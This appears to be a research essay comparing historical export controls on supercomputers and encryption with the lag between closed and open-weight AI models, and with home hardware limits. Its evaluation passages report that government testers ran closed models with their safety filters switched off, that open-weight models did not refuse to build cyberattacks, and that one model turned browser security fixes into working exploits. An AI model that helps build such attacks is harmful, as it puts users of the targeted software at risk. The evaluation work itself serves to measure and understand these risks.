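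The rules changed more slowly. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee complained to him that the company's workstations were over the limit. That September, a government committee proposed raising the limit from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Negotiators first had to settle the figure with Japan, and they agreed on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994.

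Apple had the same problem with a home computer in 1999. TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz Power Mac G4, which cost about $2,500, at 2,775 MTOPS, fourteen times the 1992 definition of a supercomputer. At an exhibition in Paris that September, Steve Jobs said the US government classed the G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to over fifty countries, according to HPCwire's *Apple Tries to Get G4 Export Ban Lifted* (1999).

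"Prohibited" was an exaggeration for most of those countries. Under a 1997 law, a company selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department first, and needed a licence only if any of four departments objected within ten days. Civilians in Moscow could in principle have had a G4 within weeks. But filing a notice for each sale is a real obstacle for a company that sells through shops. The government had decided to raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS before the G4 came out, but the law also delayed that change. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) set it for about 180 days after the president's report to Congress of 26 July, so Apple had to wait until early 2000.

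Clinton justified that summer's increases in the export limits by saying that laptops and personal computers had become as powerful as the supercomputers of a few years earlier. Sanger (1999), in *U.S. Relaxes the Limits on Exports of High-Speed Computers*, adds that the manufacturers had lobbied aggressively for the increases.

### A test of whether computers are controllable

The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned the 1995 study to get a better basis for setting the limit. Goodman and colleagues start from three conditions. Some important military problems must require a very fast computer to solve properly. Some hostile country must be able to use such a computer to solve them. And the computers must have features that let governments control who gets them.

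These conditions give a range for the limit. The bottom is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control or the best machine that restricted countries have by other means, whichever is faster. The top is the speed needed for the least demanding of the military tasks that need more speed than that. A limit set too low restricts machines that buyers can get anyway, while one set too high lets restricted countries buy the computing needed for that task. If no important task needs more speed than uncontrollable machines already offer, no limit is useful.

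The bottom of the range rises every year, but the computing needed for a given task does not grow, and often shrinks as methods improve. For example, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. Once faster machines were on general sale, export controls could no longer deny anyone the computing for a similar design, although a country would still need the factories to build the aircraft.

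Controllability is a matter of degree, and Goodman and colleagues judged it by six features:

- the machine's physical size
- its age, since owners resell or scrap computers after a few years
- how easily the owner can add processors
- how many units are in use
- whether the manufacturer sells directly or through dealers
- the price of the cheapest version

The Silicon Graphics Challenge series did badly on most of these. The company had sold several thousand, many of them through other firms. In March 1994 a version with two processors cost $128,000 and one with eighteen cost $1.2 million. A buyer could start with the two-processor version and add more processors later without the manufacturer knowing.

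The study assumed that a machine like this becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, once a second-hand market has formed. The bottom of the range was therefore 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and the study expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It found one group of military uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000, including weather forecasting for military operations and the design of acoustic sensors, so a useful limit was still possible in 1995. But governments could no longer control the computing needed for many older uses, including, in the study's judgment, the design of a nuclear weapon that would explode.

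GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) sharply criticized the study and found no empirical evidence for the claim that these machines were uncontrollable. The study's threshold for too many units to track ranged from 200 to several thousand, and it included no calculation of what better tracking would cost. GAO also found that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign companies without restrictions, because American subsidiaries dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

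The criticism of the two-year figure is fair, since the figure was a judgement and the first study itself says it could be one year for some models. The criticism is less convincing on foreign supply, because a buyer who can get a second-hand American machine through a dealer doesn't need a foreign manufacturer. Three years later, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker, because it had become hard to find tasks that strongly met all three conditions.

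### What the computer controls delayed

The controls seem to have worked best during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues know of few cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. The fastest machine the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, ran at 94 million floating-point operations per second. The Cray-1 had reached 160 million about ten years earlier. Export controls were probably not the only reason for this lag, since the Soviet chip industry was weak.

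In the 1990s more computers got past the controls. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 or 17 American machines (accounts differ), and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that, after two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial computing centre. Inspections in China were slow, and more than 700 were still outstanding in January 2002.

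Buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) calls the whole system of controls ineffective for this reason. People had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS from openly sold parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. But officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that they did not match a single large computer.

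The government could control the biggest machines for longer than the sale of G4s might suggest. A Cray C90 with sixteen processors was rated at 21,125 MTOPS in 1995, and most new desktops were still well short of that nine years later. The government may have given up some control before it had to. When it raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, it named ten companies that it said would soon be selling computers that fast, but GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was.

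Export controls encouraged India to build its own supercomputers. In 1986 it installed a Cray at its weather bureau, under conditions that kept other scientists from using it. Indian institutes then built supercomputers from commercial chips, starting with the Param 8600 in 1992, and soon had customers in Canada, Germany and Russia. The cost to American companies is harder to estimate. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate of $9.3 billion a year, but that covers every controlled technology, not just computers. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, after the first big relaxation.

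In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but the 1997 law kept them in force. In December 2005 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced CoCom, agreed to drop MTOPS for a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic. Restrictions on the fastest machines continued, and controls on AI chips now follow a similar approach.

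Hobbyists hardly noticed these controls. Americans could buy whatever was on sale. Someone in a Tier 3 country who wanted a G4 probably faced a delay of about five months, or some paperwork.

### Encryption as a weapon

American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications, and strong encryption makes them unreadable.

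An attacker can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else.

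A 40-bit key offered little protection. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

Individuals who wanted strong encryption already had it. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for encrypting files and email. Others posted it online, and within days people had copied it abroad. Its first cipher was weak, but volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped write version 2.0, which came out in September 1992 with a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland. They released it from outside the United States, and Americans could download it without breaking the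 export rules because American law did not restrict imports of encryption.

In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann for exporting munitions. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. In the meantime, MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned more than 6,000 printed pages to rebuild PGP 5.0. The State Department applied the same odd distinction between printed and electronic code in 1994, when it allowed an engineer, Philip Karn, to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but refused him a licence for a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the book.

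### The DES-cracking machine

At the end of 1996 Clinton took commercial encryption off the State Department's munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. Companies could export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain users' keys. Fifty-six bits was the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977 and many banks used.

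The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, set out to prove that DES was no longer safe. It spent less than $250,000 on a machine with more than 1,800 custom chips, which worked in parallel to test about 90 billion keys a second. In July 1998 the machine found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. Trying them all would have taken a little over nine days. At the same speed, trying every 40-bit key would take twelve seconds, and trying every 128-bit key would take more than 10²⁰ years.

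EFF's machine cost a quarter of a million dollars, which was too much for most hobbyists but very little for a government or a criminal group. EFF published the machine's design, including its source code, so that others could build it, and used a printed book because that did not require an export licence.

### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish its source code and a paper about it. The department said he did. He sued in 1995, with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's help, arguing that the rules violated his right to free speech.

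Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. People read it as well as run it, and programmers use it to explain exact ideas to one another. Requiring a licence before publishing it was therefore a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Its ruling covered only source code and left open whether the compiled form that computers run had the same protection.

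That September the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before that could happen, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after officials said they wouldn't enforce the rules against Bernstein. The case left no binding precedent. In April 2000, another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. Whether model weights count as speech is a harder question, because hardly anyone can read them.

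### What the encryption controls delayed

The government relaxed its encryption controls in stages. At the end of 1998 it dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and let companies export stronger ones to banks and some other businesses abroad. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. People who published source code freely online only had to email the government the code's web address.

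It is hard to say how much the court cases mattered. Officials announced the last relaxation four months after Bernstein's victory on appeal, but software companies were also pressuring them, and more than half the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift the controls. Foreign competition had also weakened the case for the controls. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, at least 167 of them strong. Two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, had written SSLeay, a free library for secure web connections. OpenBSD, a free operating system descended from Berkeley Unix, came with strong encryption because its developers shipped it from Canada.

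Export controls delayed hobbyists' access to strong encryption by days at most. The first strong version of PGP came fifteen months after the original because Zimmermann's first cipher was weak, not because of the law.

People who relied on the encryption that came with their software waited much longer for strong protection. Most web users outside the United States had 40-bit browsers from about 1995 to 2000, and so did many Americans, who had to confirm their location to get the stronger version and often didn't bother. This delay is the best argument that the controls worked. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended relaxing the controls gradually rather than abolishing them, partly because they had slowed the spread of strong encryption and helped American intelligence. An agency that reads traffic in bulk gains a lot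 if most people's messages are weakly protected, even if anyone willing to make the effort can get PGP.

The same weakness exposed ordinary users to criminals. Fifteen years after the rules ended, many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys in case an old browser needed them. Adrian and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that attackers could trick modern browsers into using these keys and then read connections to 7 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular.

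### Why the results differed

Encryption software fails nearly every part of Goodman and colleagues' test. It has no physical size, is available for free, and can be copied perfectly. A single leak was enough for it to spread, whereas the Russian laboratory that obtained a batch of IBM machines still could not make more. Strong encryption also ran well on an ordinary home computer.

The number of suppliers mattered as much. In the mid-1980s officials could control supercomputers by talking to a few manufacturers in two countries. The controls weakened when those manufacturers began to use the same chips and dealers as makers of mass-market computers. Encryption never depended on a small number of suppliers, because the mathematics was published and a few capable programmers anywhere could turn it into a product.

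Legal protection probably affected who took the risk of distributing encryption more than how widely encryption spread. PGP had spread abroad before any court ruled, but Zimmermann was under investigation for three years, and companies with assets to lose obeyed the 40-bit limit. Someone who wanted to ship a Cray to China had no comparable free-speech argument.

Open-weight AI models share some features with both fast computers and encryption software. Their weights are as easy to copy as PGP, but the companies and laboratories that produce the largest models and their chips are still few enough for a government to regulate.

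## Benchmark comparisons of closed and open-weight models

Hobbyists who want a frontier capability that no company can withdraw wait mostly for some developer to train an open-weight model as good as the closed ones. Downloading the published weights then takes a day or two at most. Researchers have measured the lag between closed and open-weight models more often than any other part of diffusion. Their results since October 2025 range from about two months to about ten, mostly because they chose different tests and dates.

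### Reading a lag off test scores

An open-weight model's lag on a benchmark is the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights came out.

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. yaroslavvb took its score of 51 from the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The first closed model to score that high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, came out on 5 March, 103 days (3.4 months) before GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model in June, scored 60, but the lag does not depend on its score.

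yaroslavvb did the same for every open-weight model that had beaten all open-weight models before it, 23 out of 324. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The early values are the least reliable. The index consists of tests hard enough for the models of 2026, and models from 2023 score so close to the bottom that their order is partly noise. yaroslavvb left out one small model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above models that were clearly stronger at the time.

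Closed models improve in steps, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. On the ECI scale, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, a lag of eight months behind GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025. Kimi K2.6, released thirteen days after GLM-5.1, scored less than two points higher, but its lag was only about five months. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3, far wider than the difference between the two models. The lag of any single model is therefore uncertain by several months, and averages over many models are more reliable.

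### The same model on different tests

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the model's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The lag is about six months for overall abilities and four months for cyber abilities.

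CAISI gets these results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty d with odds of

10^((θ − d)/400)

to one. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. A model 400 points better has odds of ten to one, or a 91 percent chance. This lets CAISI put old and new models on one scale even when they did not all take the same tests.

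CAISI had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro a few months earlier and found that it trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That lag is almost four times as long as the one yaroslavvb calculated for the same model. AISI also dated both models, using only cyber tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
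|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Overall abilities (CAISI) | 6 months | 8 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months | 5 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Nearly 7 months | 7 months or more |

On the general index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was closer to the closed models of its day than GLM-5.2 was, but it was further behind on all the government tests.

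### Public and private tests

A benchmark is public if anyone can see its questions, and private if its makers keep the questions or answers secret. Developers can train a model on public questions or thousands of similar ones, and copies of the questions also get into ordinary training data by accident. Either way, the model's score rises more than its ability.

In 2026 a group of researchers compared closed and open-weight models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. On most benchmarks they set a threshold every 5 percentage points and measured the lag between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight model to do so. This gave about 110 lags. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on the public ones.

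Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the researchers discarded thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of these decisions, and the researchers overruled it only when they thought it had rejected usable data. Some of the older scores came from the developers themselves. The exact figures are therefore imprecise, but the public and private benchmarks, which had no tests in common, showed much the same trend over time.

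CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also found a larger gap on a private test than on a public one. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. CAISI checked this with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 42 percent of the hidden checks, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5, and CAISI found it significantly weaker on this test than even Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent, Opus 4.8 87 percent and GPT-5.5 81 percent.

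Some public tests have become too easy to distinguish good models from one another. On one set of competition mathematics problems, all three models scored at least 97 percent, and GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8. On such a test, an open-weight model seems to have caught up as soon as it scores near the maximum.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of it used private questions or withheld answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, then Moonshot's newest model, had scored 55 on the old version (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), three points behind the leader. On the new version it scored 46, twelve points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

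Besides the added secrecy, the new index had harder and less familiar tests. Two of the widest gaps were on new tests. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and the leader scored 63 percent. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work that was also in the old index.

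Private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and run an open-weight model through another hosting company. A badly configured host can make the model perform worse, and this is hard to notice. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised the scores of its closed models. The private tests in the 17-benchmark comparison covered only general reasoning, so some of the difference may be due to subject matter.

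Hosting cannot explain the PortBench result, though, since CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. The private figure of 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high, but the public figure of 4 to 6 months is probably too low.

The lag in everyday work may be longer than either, because developers train models on the kinds of task that are easy to mark, which prepares them even for private tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the writers' own set of benchmarks, but that their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for its daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has yet measured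 a lag in everyday work.

### Short tasks and long ones

AISI's short cyber tasks test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled code does. The comparison uses 70 of them at four levels of difficulty, from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models of four months earlier.

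AISI's long tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

Two models that look almost equally good on single steps can perform very differently on a long task. A model with a 99 percent chance of getting through each step of a 32-step attack finishes it 72 percent of the time, while a model with a 95 percent chance finishes it only 19 percent of the time.

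Something else may have held GLM-5.2 back. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so perhaps one particular step was too hard for it. AISI cannot tell whether such models lack the cyber skill for a step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also has fewer ranges than short tasks, and considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month one.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

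The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, in which a model must build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The test gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 earned 32 percent of the available credit, up from 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

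Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier on a general scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it comparable to GPT-5.5, which had come out 95 days before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put it at least four months behind the closed models and guessed six, arguing that its benchmark results probably overstate its practical ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it also lagged far behind in independent mathematics tests, and suggests that such uneven results could be a sign of distillation.

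Later tests of other models suggest lags similar to AISI's ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index in October 2026. It also gives a lag of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, so the longer lags are not confined to hacking.

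A model half a year behind can still do damage. In another test that month, GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

### How the lag changes between releases

The lag is at its shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out. It then grows by a day every day until a better one appears. If each new model is r months behind on release, and developers publish one every s months, the average lag over time is

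r + s/2

If each new open-weight model is three months behind closed models when it is released, and a new one comes out every four months, the lag grows from three months to seven between releases and averages five. Measuring only on release days would give a lag of three months.

Sebastian Raschka, a language-model engineer, keeps a list of release-day lags measured on the Progress Index, a second Artificial Analysis scale meant to stay comparable over time. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of the list, gives lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out, but by 3 December 2026 the lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had beaten it.

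EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) wrongly treats the 93 days as the time Moonshot took to catch up. But it also reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so people content with a hosted version waited only 52 days.

The capability gap changed even more abruptly during those weeks. On 27 October the best downloadable models, GLM-5.3 and a small DeepSeek model, scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and also behind Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Eight days later Moonshot published its weights, and the gap to Opus 5.5 fell to 12 points. Later in November Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, which widened the gap to 19 points.

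Such jumps now come more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average since 2025, compared with every 120 days in the period before.

Because the gap between open-weight and closed models fluctuates, Epoch AI averages it over time. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months and about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its earlier comparisons on individual benchmarks had given lags of 5 to 22 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the averages to four months and 8 points.

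These averages are short partly because Edwards and Emberson use a lenient rule. They compare the models day by day and count an open-weight model as level once the closed one is not significantly better. The stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to match the closed model's score, gives six months, which fits the size of the gap better. The best closed score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month, so closed models needed around seven months to gain 8 points.

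### Looking back and looking forward

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags by looking back to the closed model it has just matched. Only if progress continues in the same way can someone worried about a new closed model use these past lags to estimate how long an open-weight model will take to match it.

Forward-looking averages have a problem of their own, because some closed models have not yet met their match. Suppose closed models cross ten thresholds on the same day. Open-weight models cross six of them after five months, and a year later the other four are still uncrossed. The average of the completed lags is five months. But the four unfinished lags are already twelve months long, so the true average is at least

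(6 × 5 + 4 × 12)/10 = 7.8 months

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that no open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's o1 on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, eleven months after o1's first version came out in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, which came out four months after o1, scored lower than o1 on WeirdML, although many people took it as proof that open-weight models had caught up.

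AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from open-weight models that matched closed ones released up to February 2026. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match those advances as quickly.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each era. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, well over a year after that model appeared. In the second, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match the first version of o1. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus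 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

Three eras are very few for a trend, and the last figure depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the paper's own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and that lag is less than a third shorter than the second era's. An open-weight model that matches the first closed model of an era may also still trail the latest closed models, which have usually improved a great deal by then.

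Other measurements show different trends. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from 3 months to 4. In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has since grown on both public and private tests.

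Some of the disagreement comes from the starting date. yaroslavvb's longest lag, almost ten months, is for DeepSeek V3, which came out less than four weeks before R1. The lag shrinks if the graph starts in December 2024, but may grow if it starts in late January 2025.

Subject matter explains some of the rest. Doubleword's *Prediction* applies the dating method to 18 benchmarks and finds an average lag of just under five months, almost unchanged over time. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. Doubleword is a vendor's blog, but its result would explain why comparisons with a lot of programming tend to show open-weight models catching up. Overall, the evidence for a general decline in the lag is weak.

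According to thezvi, Kimi K3 trailed by fewer months than its predecessors did, but "the months are denser now", so the capability gap may not have shrunk.

### Unreleased models and data-centre hardware

All these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but laboratories finish their models before then. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They assume that Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released the related Claude Fable 5 to the public. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release, which would be 289 days, or nine and a half months, after the assumed end of training.

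The comparisons also assume that the public could do whatever the testers did with the closed model, which was not true in CAISI's and AISI's joint tests. The testers used versions of the American models with the surrounding filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do, whereas ordinary subscribers get the filtered versions. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not refuse to build attacks in these tests, so for some kinds of hacking an open-weight release may give hobbyists their first real access, even though a closed model had the ability months earlier.

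Most of the leading open-weight models are also much too large for a home computer. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per weight on Nvidia's data-centre chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size. K3.1 Pro uses only 104 billion parameters per token, which saves computing time, but it needs all 2.8 trillion in memory to run at full speed.

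At 4 bits per weight, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 GB. A machine with eight H100 chips has 640 GB of VRAM, so running the model takes three of them, which would cost about $143 an hour at Amazon's price for prepaid machines. A hobbyist can pay that for an evening, or buy the model's output by the token from a company that runs it. The lags of two to ten months apply to hobbyists who do either, but those who want to run a model on their own graphics card have to wait for a smaller one.

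## What a machine at home can run

To run a model, a home computer needs enough memory to hold the model's weights, and that memory must be fast enough for the model to answer at a tolerable speed. Hobbyists using their own graphics card usually run models with about 30 billion parameters or fewer.

### How much memory a model needs

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the largest model that fits on the best gaming cards, using the formula

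VRAM needed = weights + working cache + overhead

Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes for each weight, which is typical of 4-bit quantization. (Four bits are half a byte, and the rest is for numbers used to convert the weights back.) The working cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and Epoch AI assumed a context of about 8,000 tokens, which took 7.1 GB. It added 2.1 GB for software overhead.

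For a model with 27 billion parameters, the weights take 27 × 0.54 = 14.6 GB, and the total is

14.6 + 7.1 + 2.1 = 23.8 GB

This just fits on Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of VRAM. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB and cost under $2,500 at the time. By the same formula it can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

Real files are often slightly larger than the formula predicts. The software developer Simon Willison uses a 4-bit file of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B that is 16.8 GB, or about 0.62 bytes per parameter, compared with 55.6 GB for the original (Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*).

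The leading open-weight models are far too large for a single consumer graphics card. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, and its weights would take up about 540 GB by Epoch AI's figure. Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* puts the total memory it needs at around 600 GB, which is as much as nineteen RTX 5090s have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and about 1,400 GB of weights, and would need forty-four cards for the weights alone. At the 2025 price, nineteen cards would cost up to $47,500 and forty-four up to $110,000, not including the rest of the hardware.

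Epoch AI warned that 8,000 tokens is short for a reasoning model, which can write 20,000 tokens before it finishes an answer. At that length the cache grows to about 16 GB, so the largest model that fits falls to about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 11 billion on the RTX 4090. In August 2026 Willison ran Qwen3.8 27B, the next model in the series, with his software's default limit of 8,192 tokens, and the model used them all on reasoning, even for simple requests.

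Newer models need much less cache, however. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* page shows that only 16 of that model's 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Each of these layers stores two sets of 4 × 256 numbers per token. At one byte per number, the cache grows by

16 × 2 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 bytes per token

or less than 0.3 GB for 8,000 tokens, instead of 7.1 GB. Even the model's full context of 262,144 tokens would take only 8.6 GB. With a 17 GB file and 2.1 GB of overhead, that comes to under 28 GB, which an RTX 5090 can hold. The context limit was a serious objection to Epoch AI's estimate in 2025 but matters much less for models like this one.

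Quantizing a model to 4 bits seems to reduce its quality only slightly, at least on simple tests. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, reports that a mostly 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B scored 82.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 83.5 percent for the original. But MMLU questions need only short answers, and small errors may matter more in a task with hundreds of steps.

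A computer can also run a model larger than its memory by keeping part of the model on disk and loading pieces as needed. In March 2026 Dan Woods ran a 397-billion-parameter model on a MacBook with 48 GB of memory, although the quantized model took up 120 GB. It produced about 5.5 tokens a second (Willison, 2026, *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*).

### What limits the speed

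To write one token, an ordinary ("dense") model has to read all its weights from memory. The processor can usually do the arithmetic faster than the weights arrive, so the speed has an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

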